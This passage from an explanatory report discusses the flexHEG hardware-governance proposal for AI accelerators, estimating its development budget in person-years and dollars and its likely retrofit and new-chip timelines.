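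No accelerator maker appears to have adopted the full flexHEG design by late 2026. Commercial products now include some of the necessary encryption, but the flexHEG demonstrations are still prototypes. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne proposed a development programme of $10–100 million, at least twice the roughly $4 million reported for flexHEG projects in November 2024.

As a rough check on that budget, Petrie and Aarne's staffing estimates for the enclosure, the trusted processor and network card, the system for declaring calculations and the automated checks add up to about 52–92 person-years. At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, staff would cost $16–28 million, excluding the cost of making and testing chips. At the same rate, $4 million would pay for about 13 person-years.

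Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. Companies were planning huge data centres for 2025–2030, and AI development after 2030 might still use the same hardware. But Petrie and Aarne estimated that even an easy retrofit would take two to four years. If work had begun when they published in April 2025, it would have finished between April 2027 and April 2029. By the same estimate, a retrofit project begun in December 2026 would finish between the end of 2028 and the end of 2030. Circuits built into new accelerators would take longer, 3.7–7.9 years by the estimate given earlier.
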